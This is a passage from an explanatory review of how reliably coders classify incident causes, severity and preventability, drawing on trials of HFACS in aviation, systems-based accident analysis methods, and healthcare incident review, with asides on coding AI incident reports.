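Adding coders doesn't make up for a shortage of incidents. O'Connor's trial of the US military version of HFACS had 123 coders but only two accident scenarios, so it provides plenty of evidence about how people code those scenarios but little about how they code accidents in general. In Ergai's study, 125 coders form 7,750 possible pairs, and the confidence interval for their average agreement is narrow, from 68.5 to 68.9 percent. Using a different set of 95 statements could easily change that average by more than the width of the interval.

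### Finding the causes or being given them

In 2013 Nikki Olsen reviewed 25 papers on the reliability of incident coding. Researchers disagreed about how to run and score the trials, and their choices affected the results.

If coders have to find the causal factors themselves, they can disagree about which factors are present as well as how to classify them. Goode and Salmon, in *Lost in translation*, found that practitioners who analysed incidents themselves often identified only one or two factors, and that their analyses agreed poorly with the researchers'. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes an earlier study in which three teams mapped the causes of the same event and drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links.

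Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same list. Ergai did this, as did *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, in which 30 safety practitioners analysed the 2018 crash in Arizona where an Uber automated car killed a pedestrian. For one of the three methods tested, the practitioners received a list of 37 factors and had to place each at the right level of the system, then draw the links between them. Consistency was still only weak to moderate for all three methods.

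A list tests the categories more cleanly, but it leaves out part of the coder's job. Ergai's statements were also tidier than most real reports. Ergai first tried them on ten students and revised those that the students often got wrong or found ambiguous. That is a reasonable way to design a questionnaire, but it removes some of the cases on which coders would have disagreed, and nobody revises news stories about AI this way before they are coded.

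### The outdoor-activity trials

A series of Australian trials shows the effect of making categories more detailed. The researchers were building a taxonomy for companies that run guided activities such as kayaking and abseiling. They wanted it to be easy for managers to use with little training and detailed enough to suggest ways of preventing injuries.

In *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers*, Goode, Salmon and colleagues posted booklets of 10 one-page incident reports to managers and staff, and 14 people sent them back. These coders had to find the causal factors and then classify them with a taxonomy of 10 broad codes, such as "equipment" and "instructor", which split into narrower codes and finally into 325 specific causes. The researchers expected each report to take 20 minutes, but many coders needed more than an hour.

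The researchers scored each code by comparing the spread of the coders' answers with the spread expected from random answers. A score of 1 means that everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means no agreement. Scores averaged 0.44 for the broad codes and 0.37 for the middle level. For the most specific level, the researchers gave figures for only one incident, and its average of 0.51 does not represent an improvement in agreement.

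The score gives agreement that a code does not apply the same weight as agreement that it does. Most of the 325 codes are irrelevant to any given incident, so every coder leaves them blank and each scores 1. Goode and colleagues therefore counted only the codes that at least one person had chosen, 81 of them in this incident. If they had included the other 244, the average would have been 0.88. Their method was still generous, because a code that one coder chose and the other 13 did not scored 0.71.

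Percentages measure agreement more accurately. On average, only 17 percent of the coders chose any given code out of the 81. Only four codes were chosen by more than 60 percent of the coders, and only one, "fatigue", was chosen by all of them. Coders also used several codes for the same thing. One coder filed "helmet not worn" under four codes, including "failure to use equipment" and "failed to follow procedures".

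The broad codes were more reliable but not very useful. Goode and colleagues point out that knowing "equipment" was the main cause of 1,000 incidents wouldn't help prevent the next one. They thought the middle level might be a workable compromise after a lot of revision.

Taylor, Goode and colleagues (2015), in *Which code is it?*, tested a revised version and found that reliability had greatly improved. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the revision, because the coders this time were 13 human factors experts instead of outdoor managers, and they coded 3 reports instead of 10. They still had trouble telling some codes apart and inferred things that weren't in the reports.

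In *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* (Goode, Salmon and colleagues, 2017), 11 outdoor practitioners coded a ready-made list of factors from four incidents, then coded it again later. By then the scheme had only two levels.

| Average score | 14 broad codes | 107 specific codes |
|---|---|---|
| Same coder on both occasions | 83.6% | 74% |
| Different coders, first occasion | 68.8% | 58.5% |
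| Different coders, second occasion | 73.9% | 64.1% |
| Match with the scheme's creators, first occasion | 73.9% | 67.6% |
| Match with the scheme's creators, second occasion | 75.3% | 70.8% |

The specific codes scored lower on every row, even though the coders no longer had to find the factors. Coders were also more consistent with themselves than with each other, which suggests that many had settled on their own reading of a code. Goode and colleagues tested validity by comparing the coders' answers with the creators' answers, which works only if the creators' answers are right. They concluded that the scheme didn't yet meet the requirements for either reliability or validity.

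Olsen's later doctoral research at UNSW in Australia supports the case for smaller taxonomies. It combined statistical and qualitative analysis of more than 20 classification systems in six industries. UNSW reports that it led to four recommendations, including designing a system for one domain, limiting its size and using fewer psychological terms. When Olsen applied the recommendations to the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS, reliability improved by more than 20 percent at every level.

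### Training, background and discussion

Training can remove some disagreements. After two days of classroom instruction, some of Ergai's coders still classified what a statement implied instead of what it described. For example, one statement described a construction worker smoking marijuana on the job without the managers' knowledge. The intended answer was a violation, but some coders chose a category for the worker's physical or mental state. More practice with examples would probably correct this mistake.

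It wouldn't help as much with a statement that a forklift driver underestimated the weight of a container. This could be a decision error or a perception error, and the statement doesn't give enough detail to tell which. A trainer could tell everyone to call such cases decision errors, and agreement would go up, but nobody would know any more about what the driver did wrong.

Experts don't always agree when they code incidents. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011) compared air traffic controllers with human factors specialists and found low agreement in both groups. Experience can even reduce agreement. The managers in the first outdoor trial had worked in the sector for almost 16 years on average, and some coded what they believed usually goes wrong. One blamed government and regulators in every incident because the sector had no "enforceable standards". That may well have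 been a fair criticism, but it wasn't in the reports, and the other coders had no reason to make the same choice.

The last thing to check is whether the coders discussed their labels before the researchers measured agreement. Ross and Plunkett describe how coders of reports to CIRAS, a confidential reporting system for the UK's railways, ran repeated trials and discussed their unresolved differences until reliability was satisfactory. Discussion helps catch slips and may well produce better labels. But a team that continues until its agreement is satisfactory will always end up with a satisfactory figure, which is poor evidence of how well two new coders would agree on their own. Researchers who want to test a taxonomy should report the agreement from before any discussion.

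## Coding trials in aviation

Olsen noted in *Safety Science* in 2011 that researchers had run more coding trials on HFACS than on most other accident taxonomies. The results are hard to reconcile. Kappa reached 0.95 in some early trials, but the coders in Olsen's own trial agreed on only about a third of the causes. In 2017, supporters and critics of HFACS argued in print about which published figures to believe.

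### Trials of the original categories

The first trials took place while Shappell and Wiegmann were still developing the HFACS categories. According to Ergai, three coders classified the causes of US military accidents. Kappa for each pair of coders was 0.65 to 0.70 at first and later rose to between 0.93 and 0.95, probably because the definitions had improved. HFACS was then tried in civil aviation, where kappa for 44 airline accidents was only 0.65. The definitions and examples drew heavily on military flying, which made them ambiguous to people without a military background. Kappa was somewhat higher in other civil trials, at 0.75 for 79 commercial accidents and an average of 0.72 when five coders classified more than 6,000 causal factors from 2,500 general aviation accidents. None of the civil trials came near 0.95, so that figure probably depended heavily on the particular coders and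 accidents.

Li and Harris (2005), in *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*, tested HFACS without its creators' involvement, using 523 accidents in the air force of the Republic of China (Taiwan) between 1978 and 2002. An instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist independently classified 1,762 causal factors. Across the 18 categories, kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83 and percent agreement from 72 to 96. With so many accidents, a few odd cases can't have affected the figures much, but they still measure agreement between only two people.

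Li and Harris also found that the Taiwanese accidents differed from American ones in organisational influences and unsafe supervision. They were interested in national culture, and the difference may well be real. But it could also arise if the people who coded the American accidents used those categories differently. Good agreement within one pair of coders can't rule this out. To rule it out, coders from both countries would have to classify some of the same accidents.

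Ergai's trial had far more coders, 125 safety professionals who sorted 95 ready-made statements after a two-day course. The published version, which Ergai wrote with both creators of HFACS and three others, appeared in 2016 and concluded that HFACS was reliable. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 when coders only had to pick the right one of the four levels, and 0.67 for the 19 categories. Two weeks later, 59 of the coders classified the same statements again. Cohen (2017), in *A Human Factors Approach for Identifying Latent Failures in Healthcare Settings*, gives alpha for each category. These are the three highest and the five lowest:

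| Category | Different coders | Same coder, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| Physical environment | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Failure to correct a known problem | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Organisational climate | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Skill-based error | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Supervisory violation | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Inadequate supervision | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Planned inappropriate operations | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Decision error | 0.46 | 0.57 |

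Nine of the 19 categories fall below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67. They include skill-based errors and decision errors, the two most common kinds of error in Wiegmann and Shappell's airline study, so overall agreement would probably be lower on real accidents than on Ergai's evenly balanced statements. Three of the four supervision categories also fall below the minimum. Coders could usually tell that a problem lay with supervision (alpha for that level was 0.73), but not whether the supervisor had been negligent, planned badly or broken a rule, and these faults call for different remedies.

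Olsen's coders agreed far less often. Four air traffic controllers and three human factors specialists trained themselves with a workbook, then classified the findings of 14 incident reports from Australian military air traffic control. Knowing the job rather than the theory made almost no difference to agreement on categories, which was 36.1 percent among the controllers and 34.5 percent among the specialists. Even on the four tiers, the controllers agreed only 64.8 percent of the time and the specialists 56.4 percent. These are raw percentages, so chance-corrected figures would be lower.

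In an earlier trial, which Ergai also describes, Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS. Eleven controllers coded two incident reports and agreed on 39.9 percent of categories. Four people also recoded five reports between 4 and 20 months after their first attempt, and matched their earlier categories only 36 to 46 percent of the time. They had probably forgotten their first answers, so this is a harder test than Ergai's, which used a two-week gap, and closer to how a database is coded over years.

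Coders in both trials were given the causal factors, so the difficulty of finding them can't explain the gap between Ergai's 69 percent agreement and Olsen's roughly 35 percent. Training may explain it, since Ergai's coders had two days with an instructor and Olsen's had a workbook. The material may also explain it, since Ergai used tidied single sentences and Olsen used findings from real reports. Separating the two effects would require giving Olsen's reports to coders with two days of training. Until then, Olsen's result is the safer guide when coders learn from written instructions and work on untidy reports, as coders of AI incidents often do.

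### The American military version

The US Department of Defense's version has 147 detailed codes, called nanocodes. O'Connor (2008) tested it on 123 Navy and Marine Corps aviators who were training as squadron safety officers, the people who would have to use it. They had two hours of practice with the codes, and the exercise counted towards their grade. Fifty-eight of them coded a real fixed-wing accident, and 65 coded a real helicopter accident. O'Connor recorded whether each student chose each nanocode.

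O'Connor scored agreement on each code with the same measure as the first outdoor-activity trial. If a share *p* of the students chose a code, the score is roughly:

score = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*)

The agreement score for a code is 1 if all or none of the students chose it, and 0 if exactly half did. O'Connor counted 0.6 or more as substantial agreement, which requires about 89 percent of the students to give the same answer.

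In the fixed-wing accident, seven codes were chosen by at least half of the students, and none of them reached an agreement score of 0.6. The highest score was 0.29, for "breakdown in visual scan", which means that a pilot had stopped looking around properly. About 78 percent of the students chose that code. In the helicopter accident, ten codes were chosen by at least half of the students. None of these reached 0.6 either, although "command oversight inadequate" came close at 0.56. Agreement was much higher on the codes that most students rejected. Of these, 72 percent reached 0.6 in the fixed-wing accident and 88 percent did in the helicopter accident.

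The low scores are only partly due to the threshold of 0.6, which is strict for a yes-or-no answer. Many safety managers would be content if 78 percent of coders picked the same cause. But the students split almost evenly on three of the seven fixed-wing codes, with between 50 and 59 percent choosing each one. Coders can also easily agree on what didn't happen. O'Connor points out that if the weather, the equipment and the crew's health clearly played no part, a coder can dismiss 35 codes at once.

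Later trials made the task more realistic, since real investigators don't work alone from a written summary. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, gave 22 military officers information from an interview with someone who had been in a serious aviation incident. At least half of the officers agreed on only 22.5 percent of the codes selected as causes. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, divided 204 trainee safety officers into 30 mock investigation boards and gave each board the evidence from one of two accidents. At least half of the boards agreed on only 14.6 percent of the selected codes.

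The incidents differed, so these figures don't prove that teams do worse than individuals, but they give no sign that teamwork solves the problem. Discussion can help the members of a board agree with each other, but it doesn't make them agree with other boards. O'Connor and Walker suggested simplifying the codes and adding a psychologist to investigations. The psychologist might help, but Olsen's specialists agreed with each other no more than the controllers did.

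Cotter and Yesilbas (2018), in *An Attribute Agreement Method for HFACS Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment*, put more work into preparing the coders. Three instructor pilots trained on the definitions and checked their agreement before coding 347 US Air Force reports on Class A mishaps, the most serious kind, from 2000 to 2013. When Cotter and Yesilbas later checked a random sample of the coded reports, agreement among the three pilots had fallen to 53 percent, from 72 percent in the last training round.

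Cotter and Yesilbas would have reported the 72 percent if they had stopped measuring after training, as many researchers do. The later drop may have come from harder material, or from the pilots gradually coming to classify incidents differently once they stopped comparing notes. Each pilot remained fairly consistent, repeating between 79 and 93 percent of their own classifications in the later sample. This fits the second explanation, since the outdoor-activity coders showed the same pattern. A database that relies on the same few coders for years could check for growing differences between them by having them all code a few of the same incidents every month.

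### Agreement with a reference answer

To test validity, some researchers also compare coders' answers with a reference answer. In Cotter and Yesilbas's last training round, the three pilots agreed with each other on 72.4 percent of items, but all three matched the reference answer on only 67.5 percent. On about 5 percent of items, then, they apparently agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. A trial that measured only agreement between coders would have counted those items as successes.

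Two psychologists with experience investigating accidents provided O'Connor's reference answers. They identified 21 codes for the fixed-wing accident and 26 for the helicopter accident. O'Connor then tested whether the students matched each answer more often than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

| Codes that the experts selected | Fixed-wing | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Students agreed more often than chance | 6 | 9 |
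| No clear difference from chance | 7 | 8 |
| Students disagreed more often than chance | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 21 | 26 |

Even these figures may overstate how well the students did. Two of the six fixed-wing codes in the first row don't appear in O'Connor's own list of the codes that at least half of the students chose, so the true number may be four. The students agreed with the experts more often than chance in 98 and 99 percent of cases on the codes that the experts rejected.

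In the fixed-wing accident, the experts recorded a "directed violation", meaning that a supervisor had told someone to break a rule. Only about 10 percent of the students recorded it, and only 14 percent recorded that rule-breaking was routine or widespread. Most did record the crew's lapses, such as the checklist error and the failure to look around. A safety office that relied on the students' coding would probably have retrained the crew and overlooked the supervisor's order.

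But the reference answers were also a matter of judgement. The two experts reached them by consensus, and O'Connor does not report how often they had agreed beforehand. The students also often chose a code similar to the experts', and some may have stopped looking after finding the main causes. So the mismatches reflect overlapping definitions and differences in thoroughness as well as plain errors.

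Ergai's reference answers had a firmer basis in one respect, because each statement was written to fit one particular category. Fewer than half of the coders chose the intended category for 6 of the 95 statements, and several of these described more than one factor. Cohen gives the example of an electrical operator who missed some transformer readings because of a distracting noise. Most coders called this a skill-based error, but many chose the physical environment because of the noise, or an adverse mental state because of the distraction. All three answers fit the statement. A rule that coders must choose the last event in the sequence would make them agree, but their coding would no longer record the noise.

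### The dispute over the 2015 review

In their 2015 review, Cohen and colleagues, who included both creators of HFACS, judged its reliability acceptable in most of 14 papers. They had started from 111 studies and kept those that appeared in peer-reviewed journals and gave a reliability figure. Eight of the 14 papers reported reliability only as a check on data that the researchers wanted for something else. The other six set out to test it. Cohen reprints the figures and verdicts:

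| Trial | Version of HFACS | Figure in the review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Harris | Original | 88.8% agreement; average kappa 0.67 | Reliable to moderately reliable |
| O'Connor | US military | 77.8% and 78.8% agreement | Reliable |
| O'Connor and colleagues | US military | Average kappa 0.76 | Reliable |
| O'Connor and Walker | US military | Average kappa 0.58 and 0.69 | Substantially reliable |
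| Olsen and Shorrock | Australian military | About 40% agreement | Unreliable |
| Olsen | Original | 36.1% and 34.5% agreement | Moderately reliable to unreliable |

Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, wrote to the journal that the review had misrepresented the three trials of the US military version. The researchers who ran those trials had reported acceptable average agreement, but attributed it to the many codes that obviously didn't apply, and had found agreement on the actual causes unacceptable. By Burnham's count, five of the six papers that specifically tested the reliability of HFACS found it unreliable, and the exception, Li and Harris, used only two coders.

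In O'Connor's figures for the individual categories, the average score for the fixed-wing accident is about 0.72 across all 147 codes, well above O'Connor's threshold of 0.6. For the same students and accident, the average is only about 0.10 across the seven codes that at least half of the students chose. The second figure is the one needed to judge whether HFACS identifies causes consistently, and Burnham was right that the review based its verdict on the first kind.

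The review's thresholds made this worse. It treated 70 percent raw agreement as reliable, but coders can easily reach that level on a rare code by never using it. The review also judged O'Connor and Walker generously even by its own standards, since the lower of their two kappas, 0.58, counts as only moderately reliable under them.

In a reply printed below the letter, Shappell argued mainly that "nanocodes are not HFACS". Organisations add these codes to suit their own work, and poor agreement on 147 of them is weak evidence about the reliability of the 19 categories underneath. Shappell also listed other reasons for poor results, including a lack of training, few accidents, and trials in which coders had to find the causes before classifying them. Ergai's trial, which avoided these problems, had since shown acceptable reliability. Shappell called it imprudent to discard all of HFACS when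 the Department of Defense could have cut the number of nanocodes instead.

Shappell has a point about the nanocodes. O'Connor's trials are mostly evidence that 147 overlapping codes are too many. But if nanocodes aren't HFACS, the three trials can't support the reliability of HFACS either, and the review shouldn't have counted them as support. Shappell didn't answer the complaint about averages, but rejected an accusation of intentional misrepresentation that Burnham's letter doesn't make. The other explanations don't fully account for Olsen's result. Olsen used the original categories and identified the findings beforehand, so the remaining explanations are the limited training and the small number of reports. A small number of reports makes a result less certain, but doesn't by itself lower agreement.

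Burnham's count also needs correcting. Burnham said that, excluding the US military version, two of the remaining three trials had found HFACS unreliable, but one of those two, Olsen and Shorrock's, tested the Australian military version. The review therefore had one favourable and one unfavourable trial of the original categories. Ergai's later trial adds a second favourable result, on tidier material. These trials give little support for such a widely used taxonomy, but they don't prove that it fails.

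The favourable evidence comes largely from people close to HFACS. Wiegmann and Shappell co-wrote both the review and the published version of Ergai's trial. Shappell also advised Ergai's and Cohen's doctoral research, and HFACS Inc. taught the course that Ergai's coders took. Ergai sensibly kept the instructors away from the test statements. Li and Harris, who had no part in creating HFACS, got an average kappa of 0.67, similar to the creators' own results for civil aviation. The connections therefore don't discredit the figures, but a large trial by outsiders, with real reports and proper training, would be more useful than another review.

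According to Burnham, the US Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground mishaps (Classes C and D) in October 2015 because the military version was unreliable. Less serious mishaps are generally the most numerous, so counting categories should be most useful for them.

### Whether rival methods did better

Some safety researchers think that HFACS is the wrong kind of tool, because it sorts causes into boxes without describing how they interact. They prefer "systems-based" methods, which treat an accident as the product of a whole system, from equipment up to government. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, published in the journal *Ergonomics* in 2023, compared three of these on the fatal Uber crash:

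- **AcciMap** is the one in which analysts place factors at levels of the system and draw the links between them.
- **STAMP-CAST** starts from a diagram of who controls whom, and through what feedback. The analyst attaches each factor to one of these connections and says what kind of control or feedback failed.
- **AcciNet**, the newest, attaches factors to the tasks that people and machines were carrying out.

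The researchers trained 30 safety practitioners and had them analyse the crash twice, four weeks apart. To compare analysts with each other, they used the second analyses by 10 of the 30. They measured the share of one analyst's answers that another also gave, and calculated a correlation that accounts for the options both rejected. They wanted at least 0.8 on both measures.

| | AcciMap | STAMP-CAST | AcciNet |
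|---|---|---|---|
| Causal factors supplied | 37 | 17 | 35 |
| Answers that another analyst also gave (median) | 42% | 57% | 42% |
| Correlation between analysts (median) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Correlation with the same analyst's first attempt (mean) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

All three methods fell well short. STAMP-CAST did best, and the researchers thought its diagram and simple list of failures might explain this. It also gave analysts fewer than half as many factors to place as the other methods did. The analysts received the diagram ready-made, and *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* acknowledges that agreement would have been lower if they had drawn it themselves.

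The AcciMap results are the biggest problem for the systems approach, because the links between factors, which a list of categories doesn't have, were the least reproducible part of the method. Analysts agreed on a factor's level 57 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of the links that one analyst drew also appeared in another's map. Analysts who repeated the exercise four weeks later redrew only about 36 percent of their own links.

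Earlier tests of these methods had no better results. Four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol used either STAMP-CAST or AcciMap. The causal factors they identified overlapped by 65 percent among the STAMP-CAST analyses and 38 percent among the AcciMap analyses. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 percent, so the choice of method may have affected the list of causes more than the choice of analyst did. A 2021 study found that practitioners' results with all three methods correlated only weakly to moderately with those of experts.

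None of these trials included HFACS, and they used different measures, so the methods can't be strictly ranked. But Ergai's coders agreed on 69 percent of statements with 19 categories to choose from, while the AcciMap analysts agreed on 57 percent of placements with only eight levels. There is no evidence here that a safety office would get more consistent results by switching to a systems-based method. Such a method might give a richer account of a single accident, which is a good reason to use it in an investigation, but not for counting causes across hundreds of accidents.

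EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, developed a rival technique called HERA-JANUS for errors in air traffic control. In *Validation of the Human Error in ATM (HERA-JANUS) Technique*, Isaac, Lyons and colleagues (2003) had 34 professionals apply it to real incident reports in two exercises, in 2000 and 2002. The paper reported high agreement among controllers, investigators, safety managers and human factors specialists alike.

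HERA-JANUS has more than 350 categories, so a large taxonomy isn't necessarily unreliable. It probably helps that the taxonomy splits the work into seven groups, such as the task, the equipment, the type of error and the mental process behind it. A coder makes several smaller choices instead of searching one long list for the difference between similar categories such as "overconfidence" and "complacency". However, EUROCONTROL was testing its own product, as the creators of HFACS did. Isaac and colleagues also warn against comparing kappas from different trials without looking at how the researchers ran them. In earlier trials of methods for identifying human error, kappa between analysts ranged from 0.23 to 0.95.

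### A coding system that looked orderly

An organisation can use unreliable causal codes for a long time without noticing, because its charts may still look sensible. Davies, Wallace and colleagues (2002), in *The creation of a new minor event coding system*, describe a case in a British "high-consequence" industry, where an accident could be disastrous. The industry's existing system for coding minor events, the small mishaps that might warn of a large one, produced replicable data. But when the researchers ran a reliability trial, the judgements about causes made with it failed to meet the normal statistical criteria.

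The two results are compatible, because totals can stay steady even when coders disagree about individual events. Managers who rely on a stable chart could therefore fix the wrong things. Only a coding trial can reveal the disagreement, because in routine use each event is normally coded once.

Davies and colleagues derived a new set of codes rather than repairing the old list. They modelled how people in the industry normally act, worked out how those actions could go wrong, and based the codes on the result. A second reliability trial gave what they called very encouraging results, though this wording deserves some caution because they were judging their own work. They also tested the codes in a six-month pilot, in which the system proved useful for finding trends and patterns. The industry began to phase it in only after the pilot.

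## Coding trials in healthcare

Hospital patients are already ill, so reviewers first have to decide whether the care did any harm, whereas aviation coders usually start from an undisputed accident. Reviewers may then have to judge the incident's type, cause and severity, and whether anyone could have prevented it. They agree much more on some of these judgements than on others.

### Whether there was an incident

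Gaal, Verstappen and colleagues (2011), in *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*, had two physicians read the records of 1,000 patients at 20 Dutch practices. An experienced general practitioner then reviewed anything that looked like a preventable incident. The three reviewers found 211 incidents, most of them minor, such as a referral letter that wasn't ready when promised. To test reliability, all three independently read the same 50 records. They agreed 82 to 86 percent of the time on whether there had been an incident, with a kappa of 0.58.

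Hospital specialists did only slightly better with more serious cases. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), a committee at a Dutch university hospital reviewed the records of 50 deaths a second time without seeing its earlier verdicts. It found adverse events in 25 records the first time and 28 the second, but only 22 records were in both groups. Kappa was 0.64. About half the records contained an event, so the rarity of events can't explain the disagreement.

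Reviewers had to judge more than whether something went wrong, which may help explain why these figures seem low. Klein and colleagues define an adverse event as an unintended outcome caused by what a caregiver or the healthcare system did or failed to do, so a reviewer who records one has to judge its cause. Gaal and colleagues counted only preventable incidents, so their reviewers had to judge preventability as well.

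Reviewers can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, one expert team reviewed 25 patients again after a year, and its two sets of judgements on whether a drug had caused harm agreed with a kappa of 0.74. Between different reviewers, kappa was only 0.24. The team's judgements of causality, severity and preventability were also fairly consistent over time, with kappas from 0.67 to 0.93, but these covered only events the team had found both times. Klein and colleagues also measured agreement on preventability only for events found twice. These kappas therefore exclude disagreements about whether an event occurred.

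### What type of incident it was

Coders in healthcare have agreed most closely on the ICPS incident types. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) classified 300 investigations of the most serious incidents in three Australian states. Two researchers classified 20 reports together and then 40 independently. Kappa was 0.95 for the main type, such as a fall or a problem with a clinical procedure, and 0.82 one level down, where the coder records what went wrong with the procedure.

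A kappa of 0.95 means that the researchers disagreed on only one or two of the 40 reports, if those reports had the same mix of types as the full 300. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.88 to 1.02. The upper end exceeds kappa's maximum of 1 because the sample was small. The two researchers had just settled their differences on the 20 shared reports, and one of them then classified the remaining 240 alone. The result shows that two people who have practised together can apply the main types consistently to detailed reports averaging more than 21 pages.

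Shorter reports are harder to classify. McMullan, Churruca and colleagues (2024), in *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks*, studied complaints that staff at eight Australian hospitals had made about colleagues, such as a doctor refusing to see a patient. In 395 of them, the person complaining thought the behaviour had put patients at risk. Two coders sorted these risks with a scheme aligned with ICPS, after several meetings with experts in using it. On a random 20 percent of the complaints, kappa was 0.73 (interval 0.61 to 0.85).

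The coders excluded 160 of the 395 complaints for having too little detail to classify, and another nine because the description was blank. McMullan and colleagues do not say whether the double-coded sample included any of these. If it didn't, the kappa of 0.73 applies only to the 57 percent of complaints that were clear enough to code. Coders of brief news reports about AI would also have to choose between guessing a category and leaving the incident out, and could raise their kappa by leaving out more incidents.

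### What caused it

Dutch researchers often classify causes with the Eindhoven model, which has 20 subcategories under five main categories: technical, organisational, human, patient-related and other. The analyst starts with the event and keeps asking why it happened, drawing a tree of causes until there is no more information. The analyst then classifies each of the causes at the bottom of the tree, which are called "root causes".

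Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues (2009), in *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments*, report the results of their earlier reliability trial of this method:

| Judgement | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Main category of a root cause | 0.70 |
| Subcategory of a root cause | 0.63 |
| Number of root causes in an event | 0.45 |

Analysts agreed less on how many causes an event had than on how to classify them, even though the number of causes varied little. In the emergency departments, half of the 522 events had one root cause and most of the others had two.

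This disagreement can affect the conclusions. Smits and colleagues found that 60 percent of root causes were human and 25 percent organisational. In their method, the direct cause is often something a person did, and an organisational cause may appear only when the analyst asks "why" again. An analyst who tends to stop early would probably record more human causes, even if they classified every cause correctly. One researcher analysed all 522 events, so any such habit would have affected the whole study.

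Smits and colleagues attributed 46 percent of the root causes to people or organisations outside the emergency department, such as the laboratory. But they had interviewed only emergency staff, who might see delays as somebody else's fault, and an agreement figure could not have revealed any resulting bias.

In Dutch general practice, Gaal and colleagues used the same Eindhoven model and found the highest agreement on causes, with a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for the type of incident. They compared only the first cause code that each reviewer gave, so the kappa doesn't reflect any disagreement about the number of causes. At the study's overall rate, their sample of 50 patient records would also contain only about ten incidents, too few to draw conclusions from the difference between 0.64 and 0.74. Klein and colleagues had only nine cases. Their committee chose the same cause in seven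 of them, for a kappa of 0.5 and a confidence interval from 0 to 1.

Bowditch and colleagues did not measure agreement on causes. Five researchers each classified the contributing factors in their own share of the 300 investigations and met weekly to settle unclear cases, such as whether a rule was an organisation's policy or a local practice. The study's main finding, that 47 percent of the contributing factors concerned people rather than other parts of the system, depends on this coding, so the kappa of 0.95 does not support it.

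### How severe it was

The A-to-I index for medication errors comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). Gaal and colleagues rated harm on a scale with almost the same steps and got a kappa of 0.63. None of their 211 incidents caused permanent harm or death, and 149 had no tangible effect on the patient, so the trial provides little evidence about agreement at the severe end of the scale.

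Researchers often simplify the index. *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews* groups the letters into no error (A), error without harm (B to D), error with harm (E to H) and death (I). Grouping removes disagreements within each group, but coders still have to choose between D, where the patient needed monitoring to confirm that there was no harm, and E, where the harm was temporary. That choice determines how many harmful errors a hospital reports.

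A severity score can also describe harm that never occurred. In *Prescribing errors in children*, two pharmacists used the lettered NCC MERP levels to rate the harm each error might have caused. This is a sensible way to rank errors that someone caught in time, but the patient's record can't show whether a coder's guess was right. A database that used the same letter for actual and potential severity would be impossible to interpret.

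The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has its own harm scale, part of a set of standard definitions for pooling reports from many hospitals. In *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system*, Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and colleagues asked nurses at an American cancer centre to score ten scenarios with two versions of the scale. The nurses scored them inconsistently, and the researchers concluded that the hospital's reporting system might misrepresent how severe its incidents were. The nurses all read the same scenarios, so differences in what they knew about a patient can't explain the inconsistency.

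Training doesn't fully remove disagreement between raters. In another trial, nine doctors, nurses and pharmacists attended a standard training session and then rated the same 400 cases on a harm scale. Kappa was 0.51 overall. Agreement on severity was good for infections caught in hospital but only fair for medication and transfusion events. A single kappa for a severity scale can hide large differences in agreement between kinds of incident.

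### Whether anyone could have prevented it

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical mistakes in hospitals killed up to 98,000 Americans a year. Hayward and Hofer (2001) had doctors review 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals to check how far they agreed on which were preventable. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, the doctors rated 6 percent of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable, similar to earlier studies. But in almost every case where one doctor blamed an error for the death, most of the others who reviewed it disagreed.

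Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, reanalysed these deaths along with 191 from hospitals in England and Wales. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that came from real differences between the deaths, rather than from some reviewers being harsher than others or from inconsistent judgements of particular cases. A single review's reliability was 0.23 in the American data and 0.27 in the British data, so about three-quarters of the variation was noise.

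Averaging several independent reviews reduces the noise. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has:

reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

When *r* is 0.25, two reviews raise reliability only to 0.40, and it takes 12 to reach 0.80. Hospitals are unlikely to have 12 doctors review every death. A hospital needs fewer reviews per death to estimate its overall rate, because it can average across deaths as well as reviewers.

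Noise also makes preventable deaths look more common. In the British data, reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in 9 percent of individual reviews. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the estimated noise, fewer than 1 percent of deaths were in those categories. Because most ratings are low, an unusually high one more often reflects one reviewer's opinion than what the typical reviewer would conclude about the care.

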